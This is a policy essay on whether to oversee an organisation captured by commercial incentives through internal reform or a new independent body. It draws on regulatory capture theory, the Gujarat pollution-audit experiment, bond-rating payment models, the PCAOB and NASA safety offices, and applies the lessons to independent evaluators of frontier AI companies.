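# Internal Reform or a New Independent Body: Overseeing an Organisation Captured by Commercial Incentives

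## Commercial capture and the two remedies

When commercial pressure pulls an organisation away from its purpose, people who want to correct it can strengthen its internal checks or found a separate body. A microfinance lender, for example, makes small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Large loans to better-off customers earn more for the same paperwork, so over some years the lender might make more and more of them while its website still describes a mission to the poor. Staff and donors who object could press the board to appoint an officer who reviews the loan book and can block lending that leaves the poor out. Or they could set up their own organisation to examine microlenders and publish what it finds.

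Both plans have obvious weaknesses. The lender pays the officer's salary and will complain when a blocked loan costs it money. The outside examiners see only what the lender shows them, and they need a source of income. Auditing, aviation, banking and nuclear power have faced the same choice. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face it too, with safety teams working inside them and independent testers asking for access.

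### What counts as capture

The term "capture" comes from the study of government regulation. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971 in *The theory of economic regulation*, where he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. The state can coerce people in ways no company can, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on substitute products or fixed prices. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator of American airlines, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

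Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and had reason to want low limits. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where roads were better. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. That fits the theory, but it does not show that anyone lobbied. The signs were more direct in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station but only 7,000 on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railway.

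The article's reputation goes somewhat beyond its text. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists the article's "as a rule" claim as one of its weaknesses, calling it an overstatement.

A deeper problem is that Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from its effect, assuming that a rule was meant for whoever gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this inference. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so someone always gains. On their definition, regulatory capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own.

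Their standard of proof follows from the definition. Anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could disprove, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also show that the industry acted with intent, not just that it had a motive, and that its actions were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently the more common mistake.

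The standard matters because causes other than capture can produce the same bad decisions. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, an essay by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, lists laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence. Lack of expertise may be another. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, summarise Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries such as finance, where even a well-meaning regulator may lack the knowledge to write good rules and has to rely on the firms for information. The results look friendly to industry even though the regulator's purpose has not been corrupted. Lack of expertise also needs a different remedy, since dividing oversight among several agencies can make collusion harder but may leave each agency less expert and more dependent on the firms.

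Sometimes the industry and the public want the same thing. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which licensed American broadcasters, refused to widen the broadcast band. Later scholars attributed this to quiet pressure from stations that wanted no new competition, but Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence of such pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision. Carpenter (2013) argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a correlation between what an industry wants and what an agency does can reflect ordinary representation or an overlap of interests.

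Accusations of capture may also reflect honest disagreement about how strict a rule should be. In *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) asked interest groups about 41 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations and guidance documents that they had taken part in making. Although all the groups were given the same definition of capture, they disagreed about whether it had happened, and those that had failed to get their way were more likely to say that it had. An accusation of capture from a disappointed party is therefore weak evidence, whether it comes from a safety advocate or a firm.

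Private overseers can be captured, just as public ones can. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that arises when an evaluator's revenue depends on the AI companies it evaluates, and compares this to credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the issuers they rated. In this wider sense, an overseer is captured when its decisions consistently favour the interests of those it oversees over its purpose. An overseer is any person, team or body whose job is to check an organisation, whether from inside or outside it.

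Most of the Carpenter and Moss test applies to overseers inside a company, with the overseer's purpose in place of the public interest, but the requirement of intent fits less well. A manager can wear down a safety officer with deadlines and by passing them over for promotion, and so change the officer's decisions without ever planning to. It seems more useful to ask whether pressure from the organisation caused the shift, whether or not anyone planned it.

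The severity of the capture should determine how drastic the remedy is. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement of the policy and the agency. In Moss and Carpenter's formula, a policy is worth having without capture if *B* − *K* ≥ *η*, where *B* is its benefits, *K* its costs and *η* the net benefit that makes a policy worth choosing. Capture is strong if the loss it causes, *C*, reverses the result, so that *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*. With benefits of 100, costs of 40 and a threshold of 10, capture that causes a loss of 30 is weak and capture that causes a loss of 60 is strong.

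Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, which would favour internal reform in most cases. There are exceptions, such as France, which replaced its medicines regulator altogether after the scandal over the drug Mediator. This reasoning doesn't account for how long any improvement from replacing a regulator would last.

### Drift and decoupling

Drift is a gradual change in an organisation's real priorities while its stated purpose stays the same. The lender in the example has drifted, as have some real lenders. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, cites research on microfinance organisations that raised their loan sizes and so moved towards wealthier clients. The paper uses "mission drift" to mean a break, as outsiders perceive it, between what an organisation does and what people take it to stand for. It also disputes the usual assumption that drift is always mismanagement,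 because an organisation may change course in response to changed surroundings and may do better for it.

The lender could drift without an overseer, because drift concerns the organisation itself, whereas capture concerns its overseer. Capture begins when the new loan officer starts approving one large loan after another because refusing them has become too uncomfortable. An overseer can also drift from its purpose without any pressure from the people it checks, which is why Carpenter and Moss list bureaucratic drift among the rival explanations that anyone alleging capture must rule out.

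Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what its people do. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt offices and procedures because the law, the professions or public opinion expect them. These structures bring legitimacy whether or not they help the work. When they get in the way, the organisation keeps them but works around them. It also tries to minimise inspection by its own managers and by outsiders, because a thorough inspection would expose the gap, so the inspection that remains is largely ceremonial. In one of Meyer and Rowan's illustrations, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders often go along with this, as when accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept credentials at face value. The paper is theoretical, and its hospitals and schools are illustrations, not a sample.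 If its prediction holds, however, inspection could become ceremonial under either internal reform or a new independent body.

A decoupled overseer may never have had any influence. For example, a lender might appoint a mission officer and list the title in its annual report, but never send the officer any loan files. A captured officer would receive the files and approve them.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, describe a further gap, in which people follow the policy faithfully but the policy does not serve the goal. They consider this gap more prevalent and more consequential today. For example, the lender might cap the size of its loans and keep to the cap, while better-off customers take out three loans each. Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this condition to grow more complex internally, constantly reform themselves and divert resources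 from their core goals. Adding another committee may therefore contribute to the problem.

### Internal reform and three kinds of founding

Internal reform means creating or strengthening an overseer within the organisation, such as a safety team, a risk officer or a board committee. Independent founding means creating a new organisation to oversee the existing one, or to do the same work on better terms. The choice resembles the one between voice and exit that the economist Albert Hirschman described.

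Job titles don't reliably show whether an overseer is internal or independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies sometimes call their internal audit functions "independent" when these have some operational independence from the product teams. The auditors are still employees. Removal protection, which prevents the people under scrutiny from dismissing or reassigning an overseer at will, reduces the difference between internal and independent overseers but does not eliminate it.

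Founding a new body can mean three different projects. The lender's critics could set up a watchdog, which examines and reports but cannot give orders. A watchdog needs access to documents, systems, staff and, in AI, unreleased models. It also needs the right to publish its findings without the approval of the organisation it examined. In AI, the watchdogs of this kind are third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test companies' models or review their safety practices.

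The critics could instead found a rival lender and make the small loans themselves, which would not require access to anyone else's files. But the rival would operate in the same market as the old lender, with the same incentive to make larger loans, so it may also drift away from small ones.

They could also campaign for a public regulator, which would have the legal power to demand documents and impose fines. Only a legislature can create one, and Stigler's theory of capture is about this kind of body. For AI in particular, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, industry's information advantage and concentrated resources all raise the risk of capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that firms can shape a central regulator's rules to suit their business without any corruption.

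A captured regulator can also directly harm a rival organisation. *Law Proofing the Future* describes large technology firms that promote their own internal practices as the industry standard, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply. The airline board's refusal to admit new trunk carriers would be an extreme example, if capture was the cause. Carpenter and Moss think that corrosive capture, in which firms weaken the rules or their enforcement without trying to keep out new entrants, has mattered more in recent decades.

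### The two arguments

The argument for internal reform has three premises:

- R1. People inside the organisation know the most about its work and its risks.
- R2. The organisation can give an inside overseer real authority, such as the power to stop a product.
- R3. That authority holds when using it is expensive.

If all three are true, an inside overseer can find a problem early and stop it, while a new body would start out knowing less and offer no more protection.

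The argument for independent founding has four:

- F1. An outside body does not depend on the organisation it checks.
- F2. It can see enough to judge.
- F3. Its findings have consequences.
- F4. It stays independent over time.

If these premises are true, the outside body can reach an unwelcome conclusion and ensure it has consequences, which an employee may be unable to do. The premises fit watchdogs and regulators best. A rival organisation does not need F2, and in its case F3 depends on whether customers and staff move to it.

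Few people dispute R1. Even *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which argues for independent evaluation, concedes that government regulators rarely have the expertise to design the criteria. But familiarity can also lead overseers to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that they serve the public by helping it, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture". Kwak wrote about regulators, but an employee who eats lunch with the product team every day is surely more exposed to this influence.

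Meyer and Rowan's work gives reason to doubt R2, since an office can exist mainly for show. One can at least check R2 on paper by asking who may overrule the officer. R3 is harder to check, and the argument probably depends on it. An officer who has only ever blocked loans that cost little to refuse has not yet shown whether the authority is real, so the evidence has to come from cases where refusal would have cost a great deal.

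On the other side, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* states F1 plainly, arguing that AI developers cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies cannot credibly audit their own accounts. Giving reviewers separate offices is not enough, though, because payment can sway even a reviewer who means to be fair. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets minimum conditions for evaluators: full editorial control, disclosure and management of conflicts of interest, no significant commercial ties to the developer, and no payment that depends on the result.

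An outside body that is otherwise independent of the company may still depend on it for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe too hard risk losing access or facing legal threats. Evaluators who want to keep their access therefore have a reason to soften their findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the law should require companies to share what evaluators need, and that evaluators should be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

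A watchdog cannot make F3 true by itself, because somebody else has to act on what it publishes. Sometimes they do. Moss and Carpenter cite Superfund, the 1980 American law on cleaning up toxic waste, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's vehement objections after the contamination at Love Canal became national news. A finding about loan sizes, or about an obscure property of an AI model, may not get as much public attention.

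Doubts about F4 go back to the beginnings of American federal regulation. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more inclined it will be to take "the business and railroad view of things". Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one interested party expected this to happen. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's comparison, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that the FDA and two other public health agencies had kept more distance from their industries than the federal firearms bureau had from gun dealers. It also found that the more independent agencies had built up their own scientific expertise.

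## Who chooses and pays the overseer

An audit firm has its own offices, partners and professional code, but the company it audits usually chooses it, pays it and can replace it the following year. The firm is therefore outside the company but still depends on it. Premise F1, that an outside body does not depend on the organisation it checks, is false for any overseer hired on these terms, including an AI evaluator if the developer decides whether to renew its contract.

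### A model of the overseer's choice

A small model with made-up numbers can illustrate how much the terms matter. An overseer earns a fee *r* from the client each period and discounts the future by a factor *δ*. If *δ* is 0.9, a fee of 100 that arrives next period is worth 90 today. Keeping the client is worth the discounted sum of all future fees, which is *δr*/(1 − *δ*).

The overseer now finds something that the client would rather keep quiet. After an adverse finding the client dismisses the overseer with probability *q*, so honesty has an expected cost of *qδr*/(1 − *δ*). A false report keeps the client happy, but with probability *d* somebody catches it, and the overseer then loses *L* in fines, other clients or a licence to practise. Honesty pays when

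*dL* ≥ *qδr*/(1 − *δ*)

Suppose *r* is 100, *δ* is 0.9, *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2. The future fees are worth 900, so an even chance of losing them has an expected cost of 450. Since only one false report in five is discovered, *L* has to be at least 2,250, which is more than 22 periods' fees. A small audit firm may not have that much to lose.

If the client cannot dismiss the overseer, *q* is zero and so is the threshold. Better detection also lowers the threshold, which halves to 1,125 when *d* is 0.4. Compulsory rotation lowers it too, because an auditor who can expect only two more fees from a client has 171 at stake instead of 900. This reduces the threshold to about 430, although rotation will help less if the next client picks auditors for their leniency.

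The same inequality covers a safety officer on the payroll. Salary *s* takes the place of the fee, and the officer may also hold unvested shares, which the company has promised but which the officer forfeits on leaving. If these are worth *V*, honesty pays when

*dL* ≥ *q*(*δs*/(1 − *δ*) + *V*)

With a salary of 100, shares worth 300 and the other numbers unchanged, *L* must be at least 3,000. This overstates the threshold for an officer who could quickly find similar work, because that officer loses only the part of the salary that another employer would not match. If that part is 20, the threshold drops to 1,200, most of which is due to the shares.

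Owning shares also weakens the protection against removal. An officer whose job is safe can still lose money if an adverse finding delays a product and lowers the share price. If the officer holds 300 in shares and the finding would cut their value by a tenth, the officer loses 30 by being honest, so the threshold is 150 rather than zero.

The model also leaves out the cost of accurate work. An overseer whom nobody can dismiss has no reason to lie but may lack an incentive to take expensive measurements.

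### Bias without dishonesty

The model's main omission is unconscious bias, since it assumes that the overseer knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An earlier article on the same theme, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, blames biased judgment rather than corruption. If this is right, heavier penalties will do little, because auditors who believe their own reports don't expect to be caught.

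Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgements depend on whom they work for. They gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American firms five cases for which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. The gap is modest, but the cases were hypothetical, with no real client or fee, and the auditors had reason to be on their guard. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and they had signed a consent form with the word "bias" in its title.

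In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers and sellers of a company and the agents who advised them. Each agent also gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it came close to a panel of professors' estimate of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents on a flat fee were about as biased as agents whose pay rose with their side's success, and the difference was not significant. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' estimate.

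The bonus was only $3, so a professional with a licence at stake might try harder. Still, the result suggests a flat fee won't make an overseer who works for one side neutral.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on whether new terms change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under safeguards set by the court that created the scheme, an audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years running, its teams need a new certificate every two years, and it can lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

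These safeguards did not work well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Auditors were presumably leaving out some measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

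With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, on new terms for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 on the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
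- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits that usually came within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same checks at a sample of plants on the old terms and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The readings for airborne particles looked especially suspicious. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%.

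On the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of their particle readings fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms served plants on the old and new terms at the same time, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants on the new terms. The difference was therefore not simply due to better auditors moving to the better-paid work. The firms could evidently report accurately when the terms rewarded it, which is evidence against a strong version of the claim that auditors cannot be impartial. But the Gujarat result may not apply to overseers who mostly judge matters such as whether a company's accounting is acceptable or a product is safe enough to release. Unconscious bias can affect those judgements more easily than a pollution reading,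 which a second laboratory can check.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants on the new terms than at the others. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Some of it was due to a few extreme readings at plants on the old terms, and capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties may explain this pattern. Fewer than a tenth of its responses were as severe as a closure notice or cutting off utilities when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% were when pollution was above ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty, so the findings still needed consequences, as premise F3 requires.

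Nobody can say which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant on the new terms got all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues thought that some parts would not work alone. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without improving it. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with checks. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors unable to afford the measurements. One clue about the effect of pay is that the pollution auditors reported at plants on the new terms rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. But this compares different years, and something else could have changed at the same time.

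The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. They also warned that the effect might fade over time, for example if the people checking the auditors began to collude with them. Gujarat's regulator was persuaded, and in January 2015 it adopted random assignment and double-checking of auditors, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

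### Bond ratings and the choice of payer

Credit ratings provide a cleaner test of the effect of payment alone. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

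*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's served as the benchmark, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the rise.

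The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, those likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. That pattern fits pressure from issuers better than the possibility that S&P learned more about companies by dealing with them directly. The comparison is historical, without random assignment, and does not establish which agency's ratings were more accurate.

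Investors who pay for ratings also have a stake in them. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors face capital rules that make low-rated bonds expensive to hold, so they may want a generous rating on a high-yield bond as much as its issuer does.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) goes further and defends the issuer-pays system as the less biased of the two. Its evidence includes the 2008–2009 crisis, where even among mortgage securities, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly, but it does not rule out inflated ratings, since an agency can rank every bond correctly and still grade all of them too high.

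What the Gujarat auditors had, and neither kind of rating agency has, was a payer with no stake in a good result.

### The Public Oversight Board

American audit firms have paid for their own overseer. In the 1970s a bribery scandal and the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway led Congress to consider regulating auditors. The profession's trade body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), offered self-regulation instead. Audit firms would review one another's quality controls, and from 1977 a Public Oversight Board would supervise the reviews.

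The Public Oversight Board chose its own members, chair and staff and set its own budget. According to its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), these powers assured its independence. But its money came from the dues of about 1,200 audit firms that belonged to a section of the AICPA.

In December 1999 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, asked the Board to examine whether the firms were following the rules on independence from their clients. On 3 May 2000 the director of the firms' section, Brumbeloe (2000), wrote to the Board that the section would not pay any invoice that included these special reviews until the two sides had settled whether the reviews would happen and all parties had agreed on a work plan. This condition stopped short of a flat refusal, but it gave the firms a veto over an investigation of themselves. Later that year the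 SEC (2000) described the section's position as cutting off the funding.

The SEC then negotiated a more limited set of reviews with the firms, but the Board never managed to carry those out either. In the model, the client's only means of pressure is dismissal. These firms could keep the Board and refuse to fund one unwelcome investigation, which was surely easier than abolishing it.

The Board's end came after the collapse of Enron, an energy company audited by Arthur Andersen. On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new oversight body, which his staff had discussed with the large audit firms and the AICPA but not with the Board. Three days later the Board voted to dissolve itself, and its chairman, Bowsher (2002), wrote to Pitt that the plan had no place for it. Pitt asked the members to reconsider and, as Accountancy Age's *Audit board resigns amid rules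 shakeup* (2002) reported, insisted that the aim was to strengthen the Board's successor and make it independent of the AICPA.

The Board also had problems that better funding would not have fixed. Bowsher told the Senate that the disciplinary system could not compel testimony and waited years for lawsuits to finish. Its investigators did not normally see the working papers of the audit in question, and the firms' reviews of one another excluded audits in litigation. The SEC listed the Board's "ineffectiveness" among its reasons for proposing new rules in July 2002 (Federal Register, 2002).

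The members' backgrounds seem to have mattered less. Bowsher had been a partner at Arthur Andersen for a decade, yet on the day Pitt announced the plan, the Board called for an inquiry into Andersen's audits of Enron.

In its last report, the Board told Congress that fees on public companies should fund a successor, so that its money would be "beyond the reach of the profession". It also said that only a two-thirds vote of the successor's own board should be able to remove a member.

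### The PCAOB

Congress followed the advice on funding but not on removal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that inspects and disciplines audit firms and sets auditing standards. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, and only Congress can dissolve it. The PCAOB did not break fully with the profession at the start. In April 2003 it adopted the profession's existing standards until it could review them, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*.

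The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget every year and appoints its five members, of whom only two may be accountants. The Act allowed the SEC to remove a member only for good cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, so the SEC can now remove members at will. It used this power in June 2021 to dismiss the chairman, William Duhnke.

Inspections appear to improve audits. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing auditors open to PCAOB inspection with those whose governments had kept inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other respects, but the result supports premise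 F2, that an overseer needs enough access to judge.

The audit firms could no longer withhold the overseer's budget, but they could still offer its staff jobs. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the PCAOB, and between 2015 and 2017 its senior staff obtained confidential information about which of its audits the inspectors planned to examine, some of it from an employee still at the PCAOB. KPMG then reworked the files of some of those audits. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams. In the model, the fee *r* can be a future salary, so an inspector who hopes to join an audit firm depends on that firm even if the PCAOB does not. The leak also suggests that firms took the inspections seriously, since KPMG took large legal risks to improve its results.

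Since 2025 the pressure on the PCAOB has come from Washington. That year the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. The AICPA responded by praising "healthy oversight" in general terms, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Comments on Proposed Defunding of PCAOB*.

In January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chairperson's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. In the SEC's release, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (Newsfile, 2026), its chairman, Paul Atkins, compares the compulsory fee to a tax and calls the SEC's supervision a check on burdens for business. In November the PCAOB approved a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget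 for 2027*).

Critics of the PCAOB think it had too much money before the 2026 cuts. The Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* argues that the power to charge more than 8,400 companies gives it almost unlimited funding, and that the SEC's approval was no real constraint while the budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025. The growth is a fair concern, since a secure income can protect waste as well as independence. But the cuts suggest that the SEC can constrain the budget when its leadership wants to.

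The PCAOB's policies have changed along with its leadership. Its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, used the first open meeting to ask for public comment on priorities and possible changes to inspections, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). The board has since proposed to drop a 2024 rule that would make the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

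Dropping the outside evaluation would suit the large audit firms, but that alone does not show that they have captured the PCAOB. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that the firms acted to bring the change about, and an administration that wants lighter regulation could have made the same decisions. The Act made the PCAOB independent of the audit firms but left it dependent on whoever runs the SEC.

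The SEC has been strict with auditors in some respects. In 2026, while cutting its own staff, it began hiring for a new enforcement group to pursue misconduct by auditors. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* predicts that auditors will face closer scrutiny from the SEC. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) describes the move as a sign that the SEC may take over as the main enforcer. One reason to prefer the SEC is that its cases can become public sooner. The law requires the PCAOB to keep its cases confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that audit firms drag them out so that the public learns of the misconduct only years later.

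## Oversight inside the organisation: authority, budget and reporting line

The argument for internal reform accepts that the overseer is on the payroll. It requires authority that is real (R2) and that holds when using it is expensive (R3), which means managers have to give up some of their usual control over staff. Four powers matter most, and the microlender's loan officer can illustrate them:

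- A veto: the officer can block a loan, and the head of lending cannot overrule the decision.
- A separate budget: the board sets the money for reviewing loans, so the head of lending cannot cut it.
- A reporting line that bypasses the managers under scrutiny: the officer answers to the board, which also sets the officer's pay.
- Removal protection: the head of lending cannot dismiss or reassign the officer.

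The powers depend on one another. An officer with a veto but no staff has to approve whatever the lending team submits or block it without good evidence. Without a veto, even a well-staffed officer can only make recommendations that nobody has to follow. And if the head of lending can reassign the officer, the officer may lose the veto after using it to block a profitable loan.

An overseer who has the power to stop a product, and loses nothing by using it, may also refuse too often. A right of appeal to the board would help, but if the board usually sides with the managers, the overseer will learn to stop refusing.

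### NASA after Challenger

The pressure on safety staff at NASA, the American space agency, came from launch schedules and tight budgets rather than profit. The case is still useful because two sets of investigators, seventeen years apart, asked for much the same reform.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, described a "silent safety" system that lacked staff, independence and authority. It recommended a new safety office under an associate administrator who would report directly to the head of NASA. The office would have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked.

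NASA set up the office that July, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that the office did not meet the commission's intent. Its associate administrator had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency, and the staff doing that work still depended on the programmes and field centres for money. Congress had already made NASA create separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but their funding was also tied to the programmes they oversaw.

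Later reviews repeatedly found that NASA's safety offices lacked independence. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at the field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to judge. It suggested that most NASA safety managers thought central funding would make them independent, but NASA did not introduce it. A review team in 1999 found that the safety organisation was not independent enough, and in 2002 a task force reported that no truly independent safety function had the authority to halt a critical part of a mission.

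### Columbia and the technical authority

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But the Board found that safety staff had been largely silent in the key meetings, which is a clear case of decoupling between formal authority and practice.

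By 2003 the shuttle programme was buying safety services from NASA's field centres, so its budget partly determined how much scrutiny it received. The programme manager was responsible for shuttle safety and had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. When the chief ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, they were partly reviewing their own work.

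The headquarters safety office had to sign the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, but it had little basis for refusing because it could not carry out detailed analysis of its own. According to the investigators, safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's engineering or argue in a meeting where the other side nearly always had more information.

The engineers assessing the foam strike had a similar problem. Shuttle managers refused their request for images of the damaged area, so they had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the images that might have proved it. They also relied on a computer model designed for much smaller debris. The foam was about 400 times larger, but no safety official questioned the model's use.

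The programme could also waive its own requirements. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle hazards in the most critical category, where a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Waivers covered 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The investigators thought that cost and schedule pressure could easily influence safety decisions without anyone intending it, so no one had to plan the weakening of safety oversight.

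Formal independence from NASA had not helped much either. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1967 as an outside check. In 1996 the panel reviewed a contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company, and concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. The 1999 review team warned that cost-cutting was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk.

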